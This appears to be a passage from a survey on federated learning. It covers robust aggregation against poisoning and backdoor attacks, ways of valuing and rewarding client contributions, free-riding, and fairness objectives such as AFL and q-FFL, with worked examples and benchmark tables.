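Huang and colleagues tested the rules on real networks in the benchmark described earlier. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and four malicious clients out of ten. In the two label-flipping attacks, malicious clients changed half of their labels. Clients trained with FedProx, which reached 67.2% without an attack. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, because it assumes that attackers act alike and honest clients do not.

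| Rule | Pair flipping | Symmetric flipping | Random noise | Min-Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Krum | 46.9% | 46.5% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Bulyan | 44.1% | 38.4% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 45.8% | 49.8% | 51.9% | 53.7% |
| FoolsGold | 56.8% | 59.3% | 32.9% | 10.0% |
| DnC | 58.4% | 58.1% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| RFA | 66.3% | 61.7% | 10.6% | 11.4% |

No aggregation rule is best under all four attacks. RFA had the highest accuracy under both label-flipping attacks and kept almost all its accuracy under pair flipping, but it fell to the level of guessing under random noise. DnC was the most consistent, with 55.5% to 58.4% accuracy across the four attacks, and would be the better choice when the type of attack isn't known in advance.

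RFA's collapse depends on the number of attackers. With two malicious clients instead of four, RFA still reached 56.4% under random noise and 51.9% under Min-Sum. This is consistent with the theory, in which the coefficient $(1+r)^2$ rises from 1.8 with two attackers to 9 with four. The benchmark also allowed RFA only three averaging steps per round, which may have been too few to move its estimate away from a mean that four attackers had displaced.

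The table is hard to interpret because it lacks two baselines. Huang and colleagues do not report plain averaging under attack, so pair flipping may do little damage even without a defence, in which case RFA's 66.3% would be weak evidence that RFA defends well. They also do not report the defences without an attack. DnC loses 9 to 12 points whichever attack is used, which suggests that much of the loss comes from discarding honest clients, but only a run without attackers could confirm this.

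Some rules were also tested outside the conditions for their guarantees. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, Krum's theory requires $2f+2<n$ and Bulyan's requires $n\ge 4f+3$, and neither condition holds for four attackers among ten clients. The results also come from a single random seed and are erratic. On MNIST with symmetric flipping, Multi-Krum scored 10.0% with 20% of clients malicious and 91.8% with 40%.

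FLTrust has no results on CIFAR-10. On MNIST with 40% malicious clients, it reached 70.1% under symmetric flipping but only 11% to 13% under the other three attacks, probably because its server data differed too much from the clients' data. The clients had handwritten digits, but Huang and colleagues used SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, as the server data for judging their updates. An update that improves recognition of house numbers is a poor guide to what honest clients should send. Sageflow, which uses server data to check how confident and accurate each client's model is, scored between 92.9% and 99.0% with the same images. FLTrust seems to be more affected by the mismatch because it takes the direction of training from the server data.

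### Seventeen defences and fifteen attacks

Researchers have usually tested each new defence against a few attacks, choosing both the attacks and the settings themselves. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an open-source library of robust rules, attacks and simulated data splits. In their systematisation, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two ways of training, and both evenly mixed and label-skewed data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5), for a total of 2,040 settings.

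The next table gives accuracy averaged over the attacks that tamper directly with updates. In the columns marked "one step", clients take a single gradient step per round. In the last column, they train for several passes, as in FedAvg.

| Rule | MNIST, mixed, one step | MNIST, skewed, one step | CIFAR-10, mixed, one step | CIFAR-10, skewed, one step | CIFAR-10, skewed, several passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
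| Mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Bulyan | 69.8% | 44.6% | 64.5% | 43.3% | 71.4% |
| RFA | 66.2% | 45.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
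| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

FLTrust did best in all four one-step columns, a complete reversal of its 2023 result. Here the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, and FLTrust's success depends on that condition. A company with public photographs can probably meet it more easily than a group of hospitals studying a rare disease.

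On skewed MNIST with one step per round, the well-known defences Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, Bulyan and RFA all scored below the plain mean, which has no defence. Skew lowered every score with one step per round, and DnC lost 29 points on MNIST and 23 on CIFAR-10. Part of this drop occurred even without an attack. Average accuracy over the defences was then 12 points lower on skewed data than on mixed data for CIFAR-10, but only 3 points lower for MNIST.

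Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is almost no robust defence for skewed data. But with several passes per round (the last column of the table), DnC averaged 75.4% on skewed CIFAR-10, close to its 76.5% on mixed data. They suggest that longer local training evens out small deviations and makes large ones stand out. The experiments with several passes also used fewer clients, 20 instead of the 50 used with one step, so longer local training may not be the whole explanation.

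Simple attacks were among the most damaging. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, and reversed updates lowered it to 54.2%. "A Little Is Enough", the best-known attack that uses small coordinated shifts, lowered it only to 70.1%, but on MNIST the same attack lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%. The attack needs different settings for different tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose them with a standard formula, so an attacker who tuned them might do more harm on CIFAR-10.

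These averages probably overstate how well the defences work. A rule that withstands seven attacks but fails against an eighth can still have a good average, yet an attacker who knows the rule will choose the eighth. The defences also differ in how well they cope with more attackers. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% on MNIST, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35%, while FLTrust and DnC lost only about 1%. However, DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging, compared with 15 to 53 times for most of the median- and distance-based rules.

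### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker trains on ordinary examples and altered ones that carry a trigger and the attacker's label. A self-driving car's model might then read a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. A server that monitors only accuracy on ordinary examples cannot detect the backdoor. In a distributed backdoor, each malicious client trains on a different part of the trigger, which makes the individual updates look less alike. An edge-case backdoor uses rare inputs, such as an unusual style of handwriting, so few honest clients have data that would correct the model. Researchers measure an attack's success by the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label.

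A rule that protects accuracy may still fail to stop a backdoor attack. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with RFA kept 64.9% accuracy but gave the attacker's label to 74.3% of triggered images. DnC reduced this to 23.1%, with an accuracy of 59.3%. Across seven targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues found average success rates on CIFAR-10 of 57.9% against the plain mean, 46.3% against FLTrust and 8.6% against Multi-Krum. The rate was 17.9% against FLAME, a backdoor defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. On skewed data with one step per round, however, Multi-Krum's ordinary accuracy under these attacks was 52.0%, three points below that of the plain mean.

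## Reward conflict and the value of a contribution

Robust aggregation protects a federation from harmful updates, but honest clients can also weaken the federation by leaving or holding back their best data. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, give the example of a large bank that could lose customers if it helped smaller banks train a credit-scoring model. Research on reward conflict assumes that such clients will hold back unless their rewards reflect their contributions, so the server has to measure those contributions.

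### Free-riding

Contributing costs something even when clients do not compete. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, describe a client that collects $m$ records at a cost of $c$ each. It wants to maximise $a(m)-cm$, where $a(m)$ is the accuracy of the model it gets. One of their examples uses

$$a(m)=a_{\text{opt}}-2\sqrt{k/m},$$

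where $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the best possible accuracy and $k$ measures how hard the task is.

Suppose two hospitals have $a_{\text{opt}}=0.95$, $k=25$ and $c=0.000005$, so 2,000 scans cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth. Working alone, each hospital stops at 10,000 scans, because the next scan would cost more than the accuracy it adds is worth, and its model is 85% accurate. If the hospitals federate and both receive the model trained on all the scans, the same calculation applies to their total. Once one hospital has collected 10,000 scans, the other has no reason to collect any, so the federation's model is no more accurate than the one each hospital could train alone.

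Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan prove that when costs differ between clients, only the client with the lowest cost contributes, and it contributes what it would have collected anyway. They apply this to a law that would make self-driving car companies share their data. The companies would respond by collecting less, and each would train on almost the same amount of data as before.

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, also found an incentive to contribute less data in an experiment with FedAvg. Four simulated clients each had 1,600 training images of handwritten letters and wanted 70% accuracy. When all four contributed fully, every client reached this target within ten epochs in all 100 runs. When one randomly chosen client used only a quarter of its images, it still reached the target 94% of the time, although no client could do so alone with half its data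 or less.

A large client may gain nothing from joining. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a case in which the client with the most data leaves because no other client can improve its model. The second-largest client could have gained only from the largest, so it leaves too, and the others follow until only the smallest remains. These results come from theory and simulation and do not show how often real organisations leave for such reasons.

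### Scoring each client separately

An example with three clients is enough to compare the ways of measuring a contribution. Clients A and B hold nearly the same data, while C holds rare classes. The table gives the test accuracy of the model that each group of clients would train.

| Clients | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| A | 60% |
| B | 60% |
| C | 40% |
| A and B | 62% |
| A and C | 80% |
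| B and C | 80% |
| All three | 82% |

Individual measures score each client by its own costs, data or model. In the simplest, clients report how much data or computing power they offer, which works only if they tell the truth. Contracts can give them a reason to be truthful. Suppose a record costs some clients €1 and others €2 to collect, and the server cannot tell which clients are which. It offers €200 for 100 records or €401 for 300. High-cost clients break even on the small contract and would lose €199 on the large one. Low-cost clients earn €101 on the large contract and €100 on the small one, so each type picks the contract meant for it. The server still has to check that the records are genuine.

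In RRAFL, an auction scheme that Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) describe in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, clients bid for a task by stating the payment they want. The server selects and pays clients according to their bids and reputations, within a fixed budget.

CFFL, the method of Lyu and colleagues, bases each client's reputation on validation accuracy. In each round, the server tests every client's update on a validation set and divides the client's accuracy by the sum over all clients. It passes the resulting share $x$ through $\sinh(5x)$, which widens the gaps between clients, and averages the result with the client's previous reputation. The server removes clients whose reputation falls below a threshold. In the example, A and B have shares of 0.375 and C has 0.25, so C's score for the round is half of A's, although C's data are the hardest to replace.

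RFFL needs no validation data. According to *CYCle* (2025), it bases a client's reputation on the cosine similarity between the client's update and the shared update. This also favours typical clients. Huang and colleagues warn that individual measures can give low reputations to clients whose data differ greatly from the rest.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Marginal measures quantify how much a client adds to what the others can do without it. Leave-one-out compares the full federation with the federation minus one client. Accuracy falls from 82% to 80% when A or B alone is removed, and to 62% when C alone is removed, so their contributions are 2, 2 and 20 points.

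The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages a client's marginal contribution over all the orders in which clients could join. If $V(S)$ is the accuracy that a group $S$ reaches, and $N$ is the set of all $M$ clients, client $i$ has the value

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the clients in $S$ have joined before $i$ in a random order. No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

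- **Efficiency:** the values add up to $V(N)-V(\varnothing)$, which is 72 points in the example.
- **Symmetry:** two clients that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- **Null player:** a client that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the server adds two performance measures together, each client's value is the sum of its values under the two.

With three clients there are six orders.

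| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 50 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 50 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 24.3 | 24.3 | 23.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The measures disagree because A and B can replace each other. Leave-one-out treats each client as the last to join, when its near-duplicate is already there, so it gives both almost no credit. But the model would lose 42 points without both clients, far more than the 4 points that leave-one-out gives them together. The Shapley value credits A for the orders in which it arrives before B. Leave-one-out is the better guide for a server that wants to drop one client, but it would be a poor basis for pay, since A and B could both leave.

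The Shapley value also has a weakness with duplicates. Without B, A's value would be 45 and C's would be 25. If A then registered a second time with an exact copy of its data, its two accounts would get 46.7 together and C would drop to 23.3. The copy adds nothing to the model but moves part of C's reward to A.

### What the test set rewards

Heterogeneity affects $V$ because someone has to choose the test data used to measure accuracy. The figures above are consistent with a test set in which a quarter of the examples come from C's rare classes. On that test set, A alone recognises 80% of the common examples and none of the rare ones, while C alone recognises 80% of the rare examples and 26.7% of the common ones. Changing the mix of test examples changes the values, even if the clients and their models stay the same.

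| Test examples from C's classes | Shapley value of A (same for B) | Shapley value of C | Leave-one-out for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 25% | 24.3 | 23.3 | 20 |
| 50% | 15.1 | 41.1 | 40 |

C's contribution has almost no value under either measure if the test set lacks C's classes. If the three clients were hospitals and C treated a rare disease, C would receive very little reward under a test set that mirrored the average hospital's patients. The Shapley axioms don't determine which test set is right, so clients still have to agree on one, and a client with common data has a reason to prefer common test examples.

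### Approximating the Shapley value

Computing the value of a contribution exactly requires the accuracy of every possible group of clients, and each group would need its own federated training. There are 1,024 groups for 10 clients and more than a million for 20.

GTG-Shapley avoids the retraining. As Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in *GTG-Shapley* (2021), the server stores the updates $\Delta_i$ from each round and uses them to rebuild the model that a group $S$ would have produced from the shared model $w$:

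$$w_S=w+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{n_i}{n_S}\,\Delta_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples at client $i$ and $n_S$ is the total for the group. Clients do no extra work, but the server still has to test the rebuilt models. In a trial with 10 clients and MNIST digits, this testing took about 98.5% of the computing time.

GTG-Shapley therefore also reduces the number of tests. It skips a round if the shared model barely improved, and stops working through an order of joining once the remaining clients can add little. Early joiners usually appear to add the most, so the method rotates clients through the first positions. When all clients had the same kind and amount of data, it was 7.4 times as fast as the best alternative.

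Liu and colleagues tested five ways of dividing the digits among clients. GTG-Shapley's estimates were within 0.01 of the exact values in four of them. The error was larger when clients held different mixes of digits, which is the case where contributions differ most in kind. GTG-Shapley was still more accurate than its rivals in that case. One likely reason for the larger error is that a rebuilt model starts from a shared model that all clients have already trained, so a group without client C can still benefit from C's updates in earlier rounds.

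Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, remove the test set as well. Their cosine gradient Shapley value (CGSV) measures a group by how closely its combined update points in the direction of everyone's combined update. They approximate a client's value with a single cosine,

$$\phi_i\approx\cos(u_i,u_N),$$

where $u_i$ is the client's update, rescaled to a standard length, and $u_N$ is the weighted sum of all the updates. This takes one comparison per client instead of one for every possible group.

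The shortcut turns a marginal measure into a score for agreement with the majority. Suppose clients A and B both send $(1,0)$ and C sends $(0,1)$. With equal weights the sum is $(2,1)$, and the scores are 0.89 for A and B and 0.45 for C. C's score would be 0.10 if ten clients sent the same update as A. The server also uses the scores, smoothed over rounds, as weights for the next sum. If the updates kept these directions, C's score and weight would shrink towards zero. Xu and colleagues' error bound does not cover updates at right angles to the sum. They treat such an update as a sign of low quality, but a client with a rare class could equally have sent it.

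### Paying with money or with models

Xu and colleagues point out that money, the obvious reward, has no clear exchange rate with updates. A fixed sum may also be too small to keep every client. In the example, the Shapley value gives A 24.3 of the 72 points, but A gains 50 points over the untrained model by working alone. If the clients had to divide the 72 points like cash, A and B would both prefer to leave.

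A server can copy a model, so rewarding one client with a model takes nothing from another. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) builds on a scheme by Sim and colleagues that gives each client a model whose quality depends on the client's Shapley value. That scheme measures contributions by information gain, which is how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model.

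A server can lower a model's quality by training it on less data, adding noise to it or sending only part of each update. CFFL and CGSV send partial updates. In CFFL, the number of entries a client may download grows with its reputation and with either its amount of data or its number of classes. In the experiments with unequal numbers of classes, a client with one class out of ten could download at most a tenth of each combined update, however rare that class was.

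With CGSV, the server sends the largest entries of the combined update and sets the rest to zero. If $r_i$ is the client's smoothed score, the share of entries it receives is

$$\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the shares more equal, and in the limit everyone gets the full update. Xu and colleagues tried this with five clients that held 600 digits each. Three of them had wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images, and the server withheld on average 35%, 68% and 83% of the entries from them. The two clients with clean labels lost less than 4%. The method worked as intended, but the experiment varied label quality but not class rarity. For the updates $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ above, $\beta=1$ would leave C with 52% of the entries, although its labels are correct.

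Lyu and colleagues measure fairness by the correlation between the accuracy each client reaches alone and the accuracy of the model it finally receives. *CYCle* criticises this measure because it doesn't register when clients lose accuracy by taking part. If clients A, B and C had accuracies of 60%, 60% and 40% alone but 50%, 50% and 30% in the federation, the correlation would still be 1. *CYCle* proposes raising the average gain from collaboration while keeping gains similar across clients.

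Grading models by Shapley value can cause such a loss. Suppose the server uses the test set without C's classes, gives A and B the full model, and scales C's gain over the untrained model in proportion to its Shapley value. C would receive a model with 22.0% accuracy on that test, less than the 26.7% it gets alone.

### Making contribution worthwhile

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan use graded models to stop free-riding without payments. A client that collects no more data than it would alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that point, each extra record brings the client an accuracy gain worth slightly more than the cost of collecting it, until the client qualifies for the full model. The two hospitals from earlier each qualify at 20,000 scans.

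| Arrangement | Total scans | Accuracy | Accuracy minus cost, per hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each hospital alone | 10,000 each | 85% | 0.800 |
| Ordinary federation, scans split evenly | 10,000 | 85% | 0.825 |
| Graded models | 40,000 | 90% | 0.800 |

The threat of a worse model is enough, so the server never has to send one and both hospitals receive the full model. But the hospitals end up no better off than if they had worked alone, and would prefer the ordinary federation with an even split. The whole benefit goes to the people who use the more accurate model. This could suit a regulator that can require companies to take part, but it gives voluntary members little reason to join.

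The mechanism can also make possible a task that no client could afford alone, if enough clients share the cost. It assumes that the server knows the costs, or can pay extra to make clients reveal them, and that every record from a client has the same value. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan acknowledge that heterogeneous data may lead to quite different behaviour. A rule that counts scans would treat C's rare cases the same as A's common ones.

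Blum and colleagues allow clients to have different data. Each client has a target accuracy and wants to reach it with as little data as possible. An arrangement is a stable equilibrium if no client can reduce its contribution and still reach its target. It is envy-free if no client could swap contributions with someone who contributes less and still reach its target. Equal contributions are always envy-free if they are large enough for everyone's target, but they may be wasteful.

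A stable equilibrium exists if a client's own data always help it at some minimum rate and other clients' data help it at a limited rate. Without these conditions, a stable equilibrium may not exist. In one of Blum and colleagues' constructions, three clients form a ring, and each reaches its target if it or the client before it contributes. A single contributor cannot satisfy all three, but whenever two or more contribute, one of them can stop and still reach its target, so no arrangement is stable.

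A stable arrangement can also require much more data than the most data-efficient one. In the worst cases that Blum and colleagues construct, it requires about $\sqrt{M}$ times as much for $M$ clients, or roughly ten times as much for 100 clients. In these cases, one client's data overlap with everyone else's. The clients would need the least data in total if that client contributed most of it, but its own target is easy to reach, so it stops contributing early.

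The experiment suggests that MW-FED is a practical way to reduce free-riding. The algorithm asks less of clients once they reach their targets, which leaves less surplus for others to exploit. A client that used a quarter of its data reached its target 45% of the time under MW-FED, compared with 94% under FedAvg.

*You Get What You Give* (2025) returns to monetary rewards, with payments that balance within the federation and so need no outside budget. It proves that under mild conditions these payments lead to an equilibrium in which each client's payoff equals its contribution, as measured by the Shapley value.

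### Noise and low scores for unusual clients

When pay depends on small differences in accuracy, it also depends on chance. Suppose each accuracy in the example has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. Leave-one-out subtracts one accuracy from another, so A's value of 2 points has a standard deviation of 1.4, and its pay could easily double or disappear. The Shapley value averages over more groups, which reduces A's standard deviation to about 0.7 on a value of 24.3 points. But A leads C by only one point, and chance would reverse their order in about one run in six. Xu and colleagues note that noisy training can even make an honest client's value negative.

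A low score is therefore weak evidence of cheating. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines QI, which estimates contributions but does not detect misbehaviour accurately enough, with FedGT, which detects misbehaviour but does not score contributions. In the paper's experiments, the combination did better than either method alone.

More averaging would reduce the noise, but it would not help clients that a measure systematically undervalues. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, study clients they call Mavericks, which hold most or all of the data for some class. They argue that a Maverick's Shapley value is below average early in training, because its update differs so much from the others, and rises to about the average later. They consider even an average score unfair, because Mavericks often hold more data than other clients and they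 think a client's share of the total score should match its share of the data. That standard is open to dispute, since it also implies that A should earn more for adding thousands of scans that B already has.

The early scores matter more if the server also uses them to choose clients. Huang, Chen and colleagues simulated 50 clients, with five taking part in each round and one Maverick that held all the data for one class. When the chance of selection depended on the Shapley value, the server rarely chose the Maverick early on, and FedAvg needed about 100 rounds to approach its best accuracy. Their method, FedEMD, got there almost immediately by choosing the Maverick often at the start and less often later. Including the Maverick in every round lowered accuracy in the long run. FedEMD relies on clients to report their class proportions truthfully, so it has the same weakness as self-reported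 contributions.

*Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) instead changes how contributions are measured. If the shared model does badly on a rare class, the server gives that class more weight in the validation score, much like the move from 25% to 50% in the test-set table. In a simulation with 50 clients and two Mavericks, this weighting gave the Mavericks higher rewards than any method it was compared with.

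## Prediction bias and fair objectives

Research on prediction bias compares how well the shared model works for different clients and groups of people, regardless of how much each client contributes to the federation, because even a client that contributes little has to rely on the model it receives.

A model with good average accuracy can still perform very poorly for some clients. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a two-class model trained on data from a network of vehicle sensors. Its average accuracy was 87.3%, but on the tenth of devices where it performed worst, the average was 43.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. For a model that classified the sentiment of tweets, the two figures were 65.1% and 15.9%.

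Ordinary training does little for such clients if they hold few of the examples. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Only 413 of the 32,561 people in the training data had a doctorate. A model trained on the pooled records was right for 82.2% of people without a doctorate and 69.6% of those with one. If it had been wrong about every doctorate holder, its overall accuracy would have dropped by less than one point.

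### Fairness across clients and across groups

Most federated methods aim for fairness across clients. If the model has accuracy $A_i$ at client $i$ and average accuracy $\bar A$ over $M$ clients, the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(A_i-\bar A)^2}.$$

The standard deviation can be misleading on its own. If three clients all have 60% accuracy, it is zero. If they have 70%, 80% and 90%, it is 8.2 points, even though every client is better off. Researchers therefore also report the accuracy of the worst client. In large federations, they often average over the worst 5% or 10% of clients instead, because a single phone may have only a handful of test examples.

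Fairness across demographic groups is different from fairness across clients, because groups such as women or older patients are usually spread over many clients. Suppose that 80% of the patients at each of two hospitals are men, and that a model is right for 95% of men and 70% of women. Its accuracy is 90% at both hospitals, so neither the standard deviation across clients, which is zero, nor the worst client's accuracy shows the gap between men and women.

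A common measure for groups is the equalised odds difference. For a yes-or-no prediction $\hat y$, a true answer $y$ and two groups $a=0$ and $a=1$, it is

$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\bigl|P(\hat y=1\mid y,a=0)-P(\hat y=1\mid y,a=1)\bigr|.$$

If a model finds 90% of tumours in men and 75% in women, with false alarm rates of 10% and 12%, the larger difference between the groups is 15 points. The equal opportunity difference compares the groups only on cases where the true answer is yes. The statistical parity difference compares how often each group gets a yes, regardless of the true answer.

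### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri and colleagues start from the fact that nobody knows whose data the finished model will meet. The phones that train most often may belong to people who are unlike most users. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) therefore prepares for any mixture of the clients' data:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i F_i(w).$$

Here $F_i$ is client $i$'s loss, and the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. If the set $\Lambda$ contains every possible mixture, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so AFL minimises the worst client's loss. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still assumes that the true mixture is unknown and may differ from the clients' shares of the data.

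In practice the weights move gradually. In each round, the server takes a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss, raises each $\lambda_i$ in proportion to client $i$'s loss, and then adjusts the weights to sum to one. If clients A and B start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, a step size of 0.1 raises the weights to 0.52 and 0.58, and the adjustment brings them to 0.47 and 0.53. If the losses stayed the same, B would have all the weight after 17 rounds.

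On the census records, AFL raised accuracy for doctorate holders from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. Mohri and colleagues call AFL's aim good-intent fairness, because training does not favour one group at the expense of another. They stress that it cannot correct bias in the data, such as salary records that reflect discrimination against women.

AFL suits federations with few clients. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that AFL's accuracy guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, so the guarantee is loose for phones with a few hundred examples each. Mohri and colleagues suggest treating each cluster of clients as one unit when there are very many clients.

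### q-FFL

AFL offers no middle course between the average and the worst client. Li and colleagues took one from wireless networks, where operators share out capacity by a formula that can favour either total throughput or the worst-served users. Their objective, q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), is

$$\min_w\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{a_i}{q+1}\,F_i(w)^{q+1},$$

where $a_i$ is the client's ordinary weight and $q\ge 0$ sets the emphasis on fairness. The gradient of each term is $a_iF_i(w)^q\,\nabla F_i(w)$, so a client's influence grows with its loss. For clients A and B with equal ordinary weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the gradients have these relative weights:

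| Objective | Weight of A to weight of B |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary average ($q=0$) | 1 to 1 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 1 to 4 |
| q-FFL, $q=2$ | 1 to 16 |
| AFL | 0 to 1 |

The five hospitals from earlier illustrate which shared parameter value each objective produces. Suppose that their best values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and that each hospital's loss is the squared distance between its best value and the shared one.

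| Objective | Shared value | Average loss | Loss at the fifth hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 1.40 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 1.77 | 0.78 | 1.52 |
| q-FFL, $q=2$ | 1.86 | 0.85 | 1.31 |
| AFL | 1.95 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

AFL lowers the loss at the fifth hospital but raises it at the others. At the hospital whose best value is 0.9, for example, the loss rises from 0.25 to 1.10. No single value works well for all five hospitals, which is one reason for methods such as Ditto that give each client its own model.

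The size of the trade-off varies across real datasets. The table below gives results from Li and colleagues, who chose $q$ separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | $q$ | Average accuracy, before and after | Worst tenth of devices, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8%, 79.0% | 18.8%, 31.1% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3%, 87.7% | 43.0%, 69.9% |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1%, 66.5% | 15.9%, 23.0% |
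| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1%, 52.1% | 39.7%, 42.1% |

The worst devices gained accuracy on all four datasets, and average accuracy fell only on the synthetic one. On the vehicle data, the accuracy of the best tenth of devices fell slightly, from 95.7% to 94.0%. The main difficulty is choosing $q$, which ranges from 0.001 to 5 in the table. Li and colleagues suggest training several models with different values of $q$ and comparing them on validation data.

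Changing $q$ also changes the right step size, since raising a loss to a power changes how steep it is. The training algorithm, q-FedAvg, estimates the new step size from the one that works at $q=0$, so developers need to tune the step size only once. Clients train much as in FedAvg, then send a scaled update and one extra number used to set the step size.

AFL is the limit of q-FFL as $q$ grows, yet q-FFL did better for the worst group when Li and colleagues compared them, using logistic regression to tell apart shirts, pullovers and T-shirts. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, was 66.0% with the ordinary objective, 71.4% with AFL and 74.7% with q-FFL. The AFL result varied by about four points between runs. AFL's objective has kinks where the worst client changes, which probably makes it harder to optimise. Both methods rely on clients to report their losses honestly.

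### Updates that help every client

AFL and q-FFL decide whose loss matters most. Two other methods look for an update that harms nobody. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, treat each client's loss as a separate objective. Given the clients' gradients $g_i$, the server finds the shortest vector it can make by mixing them:

$$d=\sum_i\lambda_i g_i,\qquad \lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda}\Bigl\lVert\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\Bigr\rVert^2,$$

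where the weights are again non-negative and sum to one. Every gradient then satisfies $g_i\cdot d\ge\lVert d\rVert^2$, because otherwise mixing in a little more of $g_i$ would make $d$ shorter. If $d$ is not zero, a small enough step along $-d$ therefore lowers every participating client's loss. If $d$ is zero, the model is Pareto stationary, which means that no small step would improve all clients at once.

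FedMGDA+ also rescales each gradient to length one and uses a setting $\varepsilon$ to limit how far each weight may move from its default. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the FedAvg weights, and $\varepsilon=1$ removes this limit.

FedFV takes a different route to a similar end. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, say that two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, and they blame unfairness on conflicts between gradients of very different lengths. If $g_i$ conflicts with $g_j$, the server removes the conflicting part:

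$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j.$$

Suppose client A's gradient is $(4,0)$ and client B's is $(-1,1)$. Their inner product is −4, so the gradients conflict. FedFV changes them to $(2,2)$ and $(0,1)$ before averaging. The table shows how much each client's loss falls per unit of a very small step, and leaves out the rescaling that both methods apply.

| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in A's loss | Fall in B's loss |
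| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Shortest mixture, as in FedMGDA+ | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FedFV | (1.0, 1.5) | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The plain average helps A and harms B, while the other two help both. With more than two clients, removing one conflict can create another. FedFV therefore projects onto the highest-loss clients' gradients last, which leaves the fewest conflicts with those clients. It can also leave unchanged the gradients of the share $\alpha$ of clients with the largest losses.

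Methods designed to harm no client can still do so. *AdaFed* (2024), which presents a later method of this kind, describes positive inner products as necessary for lowering every client's loss. They are not sufficient, because a loss can still rise if the step is too long. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the share of participating clients left unharmed by a round approached 100% only when clients computed gradients on all their data and the step size shrank over time. Clients that sit out a round are not protected in this way. FedFV accounts for some of them by storing each client's latest gradient, but this suits only small federations.

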